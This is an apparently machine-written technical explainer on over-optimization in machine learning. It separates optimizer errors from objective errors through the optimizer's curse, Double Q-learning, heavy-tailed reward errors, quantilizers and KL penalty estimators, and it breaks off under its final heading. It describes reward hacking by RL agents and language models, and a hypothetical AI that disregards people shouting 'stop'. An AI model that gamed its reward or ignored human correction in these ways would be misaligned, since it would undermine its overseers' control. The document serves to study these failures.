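# When over-optimization comes from the optimizer rather than the objective

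## What the optimizer follows and what it was told to maximize

Engineers build most machine-learning systems by optimization. Someone defines a score, and a procedure adjusts the system, or picks among its outputs, to raise it. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the system does: points in a video game, a pass from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a rating from a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. Over-optimization happens when further optimization still raises the number the procedure tracks, but the thing that matters stalls or gets worse.

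A system can end up somewhere bad because its reward was flawed or because the optimizer failed to maximize a good reward, and the two failures can look identical from the outside. The usual explanation is a flawed reward, and the standard name for this failure is reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey, describes it as often the result of an agent optimizing its objective exactly as specified, which exposes a mismatch with what the designers meant. For example, chatbots drift into long, confident answers when a reward model rates such answers highly. The optimizer itself can fail because it works from estimates and can get stuck or stop early. A stronger optimizer helps when the reward is good but tends to do more damage when it is bad, so the right fix depends on which failure occurred.

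### Three quantities and two gaps

Three letters keep the possibilities apart. V, the intended value, is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. R, the specified objective, is the reward or score that the designers told the system to maximize, taken exactly as written. S, the surrogate, is the estimate or approximation of R that the optimizer follows in practice. For any output y,

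$$S(y) - V(y) = [S(y) - R(y)] + [R(y) - V(y)]$$

The left side is the shortfall: how far the result falls below what the tracked number promised. Suppose the training log of a coding model shows an estimated pass rate of 80%. A thorough run of the same tests gives 70%, and reviewers find that only 55% of the programs do what users asked for. Of the 25 missing points, 10 come from the estimate and 15 from the tests. Over-optimization can begin in either bracket, whichever one grows as optimization continues. (If S, R and V come in different units the subtraction loses its literal meaning, and one can only compare which way each is moving.)

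A gap between R and V is an objective error, and a gap between S and R is an optimizer error. The sum leaves out one kind of optimizer error, in which a search has exact access to R but fails to find the output with the highest R. In that case S equals R, so the first bracket is zero, and the loss is the difference in R between the best available output and the one the search returned. This is still an optimizer error because nothing is wrong with R.

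The three-way distinction comes from *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. The term combines Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest noisy estimate to be worse than its estimate. Yudkowsky separates the true values V, the formal target T, and the AI's current estimate of the target, U. T corresponds to R and U to S. An obvious remedy, having the AI treat its goal as something it is still estimating and improve that estimate, addresses only the gap between U and T. As the AI learns more, U converges toward T and the errors that came from a poor estimate tend to disappear, but T still departs from V in the same places, and a more capable system searches those places more thoroughly.

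In the entry's example, closing the first gap makes matters worse. Designers define the target in terms of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats a human warning as evidence about its target. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and calculates that giving people heroin would best achieve the target as defined. Shouts of "stop" no longer give it any new information about the target, so they don't change what it does.

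Whether S converges to R depends on what "more optimization" means. Spending more data or computation on the estimate shrinks the gap between S and R, provided the estimate is not biased. Comparing more candidates without improving the estimate widens the gap for whichever candidate wins.

Two related sets of terms are easy to confuse with the ones used here. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the gap between the specified objective (R) and the intended goal (V) the outer alignment problem. Its inner alignment problem is the gap between the specified objective and the goal of a trained model that itself runs a search. S differs from that model's goal because it belongs to the training procedure rather than to the model that training produces. The "reward-result gap" described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al.,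 2018) is closer to optimizer error. That paper points out that an agent with a correctly aligned reward may still behave badly because it never converges to the best policy, and it lists causes such as sparse rewards, bad training settings and too little exploration.

### How common training methods arrive at a surrogate

A language model is a policy: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, J, averaged over all the responses the model might give. Nobody can compute that average, since there are far too many responses, so training samples a few and estimates from them how to change the model's weights θ. This is the policy gradient:

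$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes response y more probable. The first factor, A, is the advantage, and it sets how far to move and whether to move toward the response or away from it:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x)$$

Here b is a baseline, for instance the average reward on that prompt. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting b does not change the gradient on average, as long as b does not depend on the particular response. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, which is considerable because the estimate uses a small number of samples and many rewards are either 0 or 1.

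Where the baseline comes from differs between methods. The older standard, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of G responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

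If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, and some researchers have proposed dropping this step. DeepSeekMath's run sampled 64 responses per question. Like PPO, GRPO clips its updates so that a single batch cannot change the probability of a response too much.

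Most training from human preferences adds a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$J_{\text{penalized}} = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. In this direction, it grows large when the new model favours responses that the reference model found improbable. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and put the penalty directly into the training loss, whereas PPO-style training had subtracted it from the reward. According to Lambert, many recent runs that train reasoning on checkable answers omit the penalty. It makes sense to count the penalty as part of S, because designers add it to restrain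 the procedure and few of them value closeness to the old model for its own sake.

Best-of-n involves no training at all. The model draws n responses and a scoring function picks one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le n} S(x, y_i)$$

If the scores are exact, S equals R, and a larger n can only raise the winner's R. With noisy scores, a larger n also makes it more likely that some candidate gets a high S by luck.

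### Three signatures

Measuring all three quantities helps tell the two gaps apart. When S rises while R falls, the fault is in the optimizer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the classic example. It studied DQN, an agent that plays Atari games by estimating the future reward of each possible move. On two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates climbed so steeply that the plots need a logarithmic scale, and "the scores drop when the overestimations begin." The reward there comes from the game's own score, so a faulty stand-in for the score can't explain the drop. The study also trained Double DQN, which partly separates choosing the best-looking move from estimating its worth. Its learning was much more stable on the same games, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates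 in every game it measured except Montezuma's Revenge. The later paper's own variant reduced the overestimation in 42 of 57 games and played better in 47.

When R rises while V falls, the objective is at fault. Another Atari experiment, which Leike and colleagues reproduce from work by Ibarz and colleagues, shows this. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch to maximize its output. The agent's reward under the frozen model kept rising while its true game score plummeted. The game score supplied R in the DQN study, but here it is V because the experimenters told the agent to maximize the reward model's output instead.

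*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues that matches this signature. Under that definition, reward hacking is the regime in which optimizing an imperfect proxy strictly lowers expected performance under the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* adds cases where the reward rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in its environment, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Both kinds of case fall between R and V if R is the reward that the environment, as built, actually gives.

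The third signature is easier to misread. Neither R nor V rises, or both level off well below what was attainable, because the procedure failed to optimize. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) contains a teaching example in which this failure closely resembles reward hacking. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts in one corner and should reach a goal in the opposite corner, worth +10. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10, and each ordinary step earns −0.1. When the reward for falling into a pit is changed from −10 to +5, the trained agent heads for a pit in all ten runs, as if it were exploiting a badly chosen reward.

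When the edited reward gives +5 for falling into the pit, the agent ends there in all ten runs, although the best policy still goes to the goal. An exact calculation, discounting later rewards by 5% a step, values the goal at 6.38 and the pit at about 4.0. The pit is four steps away and the goal eight, and falling in ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, the best policy does go to the pit, for a value of 16.86, and the agent again ends there in all ten runs. The agent behaves the same way in both settings, but it maximizes the edited reward only at +20. Jueng admits to having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking.

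On a grid of 25 cells, one can compute the best policy and determine whether over-optimization comes from the optimizer or the objective. Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model, and a training log typically records only S, so separating the two causes requires tests designed for that purpose.

### Errors that stay and errors that change

To sort real cases into the two gaps, we have to decide what R is when the score is unreliable. The decision should depend on whether scoring the same output again gives the same error.

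Suppose a verifier, the program or model that marks answers right or wrong during training, makes random mistakes afresh each time. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average mark is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = a + (1 - a - b)\,R$$

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The contrast has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but the policy that is best under R is still best under the average mark, and repeated marking would recover the ranking. Redrawn noise is therefore a flaw in how the optimizer learns about R, and more samples reduce it. Consistent with this, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, finds that random errors mostly delay learning. It also reports that under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, these errors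 lower the final result by an amount that depends strongly on the model. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the penalty keeps its full size while the reward contrast shrinks, unless training rescales the rewards. Here, that is equivalent to raising β by about 43%.

A learned reward model's mistakes, by contrast, are fixed once its training ends, so the same bad answer gets the same inflated rating every time, and averaging cannot help. A perfect optimizer would find that answer and produce nothing else. Such errors belong to the objective. The designers told the system to maximize the reward model's output, so that output is R, and the mistake is a difference between R and V. The same holds for a verifier that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, false positives that the policy can learn to exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic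 errors that it cannot trigger do only gradual or bounded damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found, in controlled experiments, that consistent verifier errors may slow training, limit how much it improves the policy, or make it collapse, depending on their type. Fixed errors therefore don't always ruin training, and the overall error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome.

A small selection set that is reused many times falls between the two. Suppose a team picks among versions of a system by their pass rate on the same 100 problems. A version whose true rate is 50% will typically score within about five points of that, depending on which problems the team drew. In that respect the error is noise. But the team drew the problems only once, so a version that happens to suit them will score well on every repeat, just as an answer that a reward model overrates does. More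 rounds of selection favour such versions. If the aim was good performance on problems of this kind, R is the average over all of them, S is the score on the 100, and the error comes from the optimizer. Testing on fresh problems from the same source would expose it. If the instruction was literally to maximize the score on those 100, the error is in the objective. Lambert similarly distinguishes overfitting, where both measurements concern the same task on different data, from over-optimization proper, where the metric "was never quite right."

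Other authors draw the boundary elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a measure that equals the goal plus random noise, and call the resulting disappointment "regressional" Goodhart, one of four varieties. They treat noise as a gap between proxy and goal, with no separate R between the two. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish misspecification from three technical errors: a model class too limited to contain the ideal solution, finite data in place of the whole population, and an algorithm that stops short of the best solution. But they single out finite data as the error that directly alters the learning objective, which moves the small selection set toward the objective's side. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's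 book, moves the boundary the other way for reward models. It treats their fixed mistakes as estimation error, which optimization amplifies by concentrating on the regions where the mistakes are largest. That view suits anyone who can collect more preference data, but it fits less well when the reward model is finished and only the optimizer can change. Lambert lists much the same sources of error and calls it an open question which of them cause the failures seen in practice.

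Wherever the boundary is drawn, the sum at the start divides up the size of a shortfall, but not necessarily its causes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy gradient in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. In the simplest version, training raises a response's score inside the model (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. A mediocre response with probability 0.3 and advantage 0.2 gains at a rate of 0.06, while an excellent but rare one, with probability 0.01 and advantage 0.9, gains at 0.009. The mediocre response can gain so much probability that training stalls around it for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly scores the mediocre response too low can then bring the model to the excellent one sooner than the correct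 reward would, so an error in the objective compensates for a weakness in the optimizer. The paper also adjusts the usual accuracy measure for reward models to account for which mistakes do harm. The adjusted measure typically predicted a language model's performance after training better than the original, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

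## Why picking the best of many noisy estimates disappoints

An estimate can be right on average and still tend to be too high when it wins a comparison. Suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. Each bidder is right on average, but the winning bid is probably above $10. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which classroom bidders competed for a jar worth $8.00, and the winning bid averaged $10.01. The same review reports that groups of three or four bidders made part of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

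A single decision-maker with no rivals has the same problem. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They named the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. The options could also be moves in a game or the n responses in best-of-n.

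### A short proof

Let each option have a true score R and an estimate S that equals R on average. Call the option with the highest estimate "win" and the option with the highest true score "best". Averaging over the noise,

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{win}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{best}}] \;=\; R_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{win}}]$$

The first inequality holds because the winner has the highest estimate by definition. The equality holds because the noise doesn't affect which option is truly best, so that option's estimate is still unbiased. The last inequality holds because no option has a higher true score than the best one. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, equal in size or normally distributed.

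The expected disappointment is the difference between the two ends of this chain, and it has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{win}} - R_{\text{win}}] = \big(\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{win}}] - R_{\text{best}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{best}} - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{win}}]\big)$$

The first bracket measures how far the winning estimate exceeds the best available score. This excess is harmless unless someone relies on the estimate. The second bracket measures the value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option, which is the actual harm.

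In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Picking the highest estimate does no harm, since all three options are worth the same. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

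Disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring values differ by 1, the same size as the noise, the optimizer picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they differ by 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

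For a difference of 1, the 0.54 splits into about 0.22 of overstatement and 0.32 of lost value. Someone who ignored the estimates and chose at random would lose 1.0 on average, so the disappointed optimizer still does far better. (The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. That matches the overstatement alone, so the faulty simulation may have left out the lost value.)

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he writes that the optimizer's decisions aren't bad, but the estimate of what they will yield is too optimistic. Critics on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, make the point with an imaginary system that ranks options without estimating their values. It makes the same choices as a system that does estimate them, but it has no estimates for the results to fall short of. If the ranking is as good as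 the evidence allows, these critics see no reason to worry about the estimates.

They are right when every option's estimate is equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options in advance. Smith and Winkler's remedy shows why, and where the argument fails.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy treats an estimate as evidence and combines it with a prior, a distribution that describes what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose true scores have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate of option i has noise with standard deviation s<sub>i</sub>. If everything is normal, the best guess about option i's true score is

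$$\hat{R}_i = m + \lambda_i\,(S_i - m), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage barely changes a precise estimate but moves a very noisy one almost all the way to the mean. A team with no prior can estimate m and τ from the options themselves. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, does this to adjust its measured gains, which totaled 29.4% before the adjustment.

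Shrinkage removes the disappointment because it accounts for what the decision-maker knows when choosing. An unbiased estimate is right on average if the true score stays fixed and the noise varies. But the decision-maker already has the estimates and is uncertain about the true scores. The shrunken estimate is the average true score given those estimates. Picking the highest one adds no bias, because the choice depends only on the same estimates.

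If every estimate is equally noisy, λ is the same for all options and shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The decision-maker chooses the same option but expects less of it. If the noise differs, the order can change. For example, suppose the prior has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Option A has an estimate of 12 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and option B has an estimate of 15 with a noise standard deviation of 4. Shrinkage brings A to 11.6 and B to 11.0, so A is the better choice despite its lower estimate.

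That reversal depends on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 2, A shrinks to about 12.0 and B only to 14.3, so B wins again. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Yudkowsky argues in his Arbital entry that the remedy assumes the prior and the noise estimates are correct, and that a search over a very wide space will tend to find any place where they aren't. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a paper on online product experiments, describes the choice of prior as especially delicate under selection. It proposes shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to reduce the damage from a poor prior.

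*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the treatment that a model ranks highest achieves nothing, even though the model predicts its data accurately, the data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the analysts evaluate the model on a separate part of the sample. The model is wrong mainly where data are sparse, and the apparent optimum lies there. The example is stylized, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression behaves similarly when there are many variables.

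The shrinkage formula also describes what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. If λ is 0.5, options whose estimates are 4 above the mean are truly only 2 above it on average. Selecting harder, for estimates 8 above the mean, doubles both the average true gain and the shortfall, to 4 each. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of overstatement for language-model systems that choose among their own revisions. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his entry that when the observed and desired quantities are correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest observed value is still the best strategy. Regression to the mean therefore makes the optimizer's estimates more misleading as selection gets harder, but it doesn't make the results worse, so something else has to go wrong for the true score to stall or fall.

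### When noisy options crowd out good ones

One such thing is that poor options may have noisier estimates than good ones. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner illustrates this with a raffle whose winner chooses a prize. One prize is a book worth 10, which the winner judges with noise of 1. The others are n widgets, each worth 1, which the winner judges with noise of 4. The winner takes whichever prize looks best.

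A single widget looks better than the book about 1.5% of the time. The difference between the two estimates averages 9 in the book's favour and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12, so the widget needs an error of nearly 2.2 standard deviations. Adding more widgets gives that error more chances to occur:

| Number of widgets | Chance that a widget wins | Average estimate of the winning prize | Average true worth of the winning prize |
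|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 13% | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 68% | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 14.0 | 1.0 |

This over-optimization comes entirely from the optimizer. The estimate of the chosen prize rises as its true worth collapses, even though every estimate is unbiased, the winner wants the right thing, and the book is always available. Shrinkage helps if the prior is reasonable. With a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a widget that looks worth 14 shrinks to 1.8 and a book that looks worth 10 shrinks to 5.5. The winner then chooses the book, even though shrinkage badly undervalues it.

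The curse can occur with only a few options. Yudkowsky's entry describes ten possible actions, five worth $10 with noise of $2 and five worth −$20 with noise of $100. An optimizer picks a bad action about 90% of the time, because at least one of them usually looks better than all of the good ones. It ends up with about −$17 on average, while choosing at random would yield −$5. An optimizer can therefore do worse than someone who doesn't optimize when the worst options are also the hardest to assess, although some commenters have argued that the curse leaves the optimizer disappointed but still better off.

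If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so the shared error does not change which option is picked. The damage depends on how much the errors differ between options, compared with how much the options' true values differ.

### The same bias inside a learning rule

The number attached to a choice also matters if the optimizer uses it again. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agent DQN, does this at every step. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the method moves its estimate toward a target:

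$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second term should be the value of the best action in the new state, but it is the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. The inflated target then becomes part of the estimate for the earlier state, which is used in turn to update the estimates for other states.

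Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the excess is 0.057 per update. If this happens at every state, the excess accumulates toward 0.057 / (1 − 0.95), or 1.14. In the task Thrun and Schwartz studied, a simulated robot got a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, so a bias of that size would exceed the total reward available.

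Their most successful version of the robot failed to learn at all with a discount factor of 0.98 or more. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets. They also calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, learning should fail on a path of 60 steps with five actions at each step if ε exceeds about 0.009.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses an even simpler example, roulette. The player can place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walk away, which earns $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning estimated the value of each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better learning-rate schedule, the estimates were still near $9.60.

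*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* points out that overestimation is harmless if it raises all values equally. In roulette, the values of all the bets are inflated by nearly the same amount, but the value of walking away stays at zero, because walking away ends the game and no inflated estimate of a later state feeds into that value. An agent that acted on these estimates would therefore always keep betting.

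Van Hasselt's solution keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To update A, the method uses A to choose the action and B to value it:

$$Y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s', a')\big)$$

An option may look best in A because of a lucky error, but B's error is independent of A's. In the simple setting of the proof above, B's estimate of the chosen option therefore averages to the option's true score, E[R<sub>win</sub>]. This removes the overstatement in the first bracket but not the lost value in the second, because A can still choose the wrong option. Van Hasselt therefore warns that the double estimator can underestimate the best available value.

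His second experiment shows that an algorithm can make better decisions without much more accurate value estimates. On a small grid where each ordinary step earned either −12 or +10 at random, Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly closer than Q-learning's to the correct figure of 0.36, so it was apparently better at ranking the actions than at estimating their values.

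The highest estimate can be too high even without random noise. The later Atari study proved that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)), where C is the average squared error. These errors can be constant, for example because a neural network is too simple to represent the true values or has seen too few states. More samples of a noisy reward wouldn't remove them, but a second network with different errors might help.

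### When errors have heavy tails

Selection can also fail when errors are occasionally enormous. If errors are normally distributed, extreme ones are so rare that a very high estimate usually reflects real quality as well as luck. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. If errors follow such a distribution, a very high estimate usually comes from one huge error and is almost no evidence of quality.

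*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the consequences for training language models with a learned reward. It writes the reward R as the intended value V plus an error, so its result concerns a flawed objective, but the arithmetic of selection is the same for noise in S.

In the simplest version, we keep only the outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold and measure their average true value, V. Suppose the error is independent of V. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the threshold rises, the average V of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs, so extreme selection achieves no more than no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of the kept outputs instead grows without bound.

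Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty need not prevent the first outcome when rewards are heavy-tailed. However high the target reward and however small the allowed KL divergence from the reference model, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. The policy they construct is almost identical to the reference model, but it produces a very rare, very highly rewarded kind of output slightly more often.

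For example, suppose the probability that the reference model's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. A new policy gives a total probability of 1 in 100,000 to outputs with rewards above a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

$$10^{-5} \times \ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003$$

so even a strong penalty would barely register the change. If the probability of exceeding t fell exponentially, as e<sup>−t</sup>, the same change would cost a divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case the policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. If V itself is light-tailed, its average stays about where it was.

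The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which could still produce good results. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. A targeted search for texts with extreme rewards found nothing that a policy could exploit at low divergence. Producing the highest-reward text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. Capping the reward also rules out the problem, but it risks hiding real differences between very good outputs.

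Light tails don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising V if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward itself is noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But as in the raffle, stricter selection increasingly favours mediocre outputs whose scores happen to be too high, and the average V of the selected outputs levels off.

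### Three responses

Yudkowsky concludes from the curse that a powerful optimizer searching a wide space will tend to find whatever errors exist in its estimates, its prior or the rule meant to keep it cautious. He thinks this also applies to systems that don't list their options and compare them. For example, a training procedure that uses gradient ascent on an imperfect estimate can also select for the estimate's upward errors. But he concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

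If the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, picking the highest estimate makes it too optimistic but leaves the ranking sound. Serious harm requires some further condition, such as noisier estimates for poor options, heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on quality. These conditions aren't unusual, since unfamiliar options are often both worse and harder to judge. Still, showing that stronger optimization will make things worse requires an argument about the particular errors involved.

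Turner thinks the fault lies in designs that search for whatever plan an evaluation procedure rates highest. He compares two children. One wants to do things that his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. As the first child becomes cleverer, he has a reason to look for actions that fool his mother. The second has no such reason, because he isn't seeking a high rating.

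People, Turner observes, usually consider a handful of plans. A bad mood might spoil their judgement of one of three research projects, but the mistake would be small. The same holds for caring about others. Turner expects that his own imperfect grasp of what his brother values would not lead him to ruin his brother's life, even if he became much more intelligent. (He has since called his presentation of the raffle and this argument somewhat confused.)

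The raffle example partly supports Turner's view. Mistakes are rare with one widget and almost certain with 1,000, so a system that compares few options avoids much of the danger. But the ten-action example shows that even a few options can be too many if the bad ones are hard enough to judge. Critics of Turner's view add that if an earlier process selected the two or three plans on a short list, it matters what that process selected for. A trained model that never searches for the highest-rated plan may itself be the product of a search over many possible models.

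A third response keeps the optimizer and limits how hard it optimizes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. The motivating example in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), is a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that designers consider reasonably safe, such as what people normally do. It ranks those actions by estimated score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

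This comes with a bound that doesn't depend on what is wrong with the score. If the base distribution gives an action probability p₀(a), the quantilizer gives it at most p₀(a)/q. For any harm that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

Suppose one in a million of the base actions would cause a disaster. With q at 1%, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the faulty score ranks every disastrous action at the top, in which case a pure maximizer would always choose one. Best-of-n has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, because drawing n responses can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

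The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee good results. In the raffle with 1,000 widgets, a quantilizer that picks at random among the ten best-looking prizes gets the book about 4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the maximizer, but it still usually gets a widget. And if the possible losses are small and known in advance, there may be little reason to limit optimization, because an optimizer whose score can overstate the true value by at most c will never do worse than its estimate minus c.

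The designers also have to choose the base distribution and q, and Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to exploit any loophole in a definition of mild optimization. One loophole is that the bound covers only a single draw. A system that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with q at 10% could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as the base distribution would. To keep the factor at ten, the system would have to draw complete ten-step plans from a base distribution of such plans that the designers trust.

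## Biased gradient estimates and the KL penalty

Language-model training usually limits optimization with a KL penalty rather than a quantilizer. But if the training code computes the penalty's gradient incorrectly, the penalty can be far weaker than its formula implies, or have no effect at all. The fault is then in the gradient computation, not in the reward or the formula, and sampling more responses doesn't remove it.

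### Estimating the divergence from samples

The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could give:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

As with the average reward, training code can only estimate this from the few responses it has sampled. For each one it computes r = π<sub>ref</sub>(y)/π(y), the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. (Here r is a ratio, not a reward.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators built from this ratio:

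$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The first, k1, is the quantity inside the average, so it is unbiased. It is also noisy, and it is negative on many samples although the divergence never is. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. Under the policy, r averages Σ π(y) · π<sub>ref</sub>(y)/π(y) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 is unbiased too. k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

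In Schulman's test on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value for k1 and only 1.42 times for k3. The k2 estimator varied as little as k3 but was biased, by 0.2% in that test and by 25% when the true divergence was 0.5. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. He was writing about measuring the divergence, which researchers often do just to monitor training.

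k3 can fail badly even when it is used only to measure the KL divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew samples from a distribution much narrower than the reference, where the true divergence was 1.13. In each of four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged about 1.13, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. k3 is still unbiased in this case, but its variance is infinite. Its expected value depends on extremely rare samples with an enormous r, and a run of ordinary length seldom includes enough of them.

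### The missing half of the gradient

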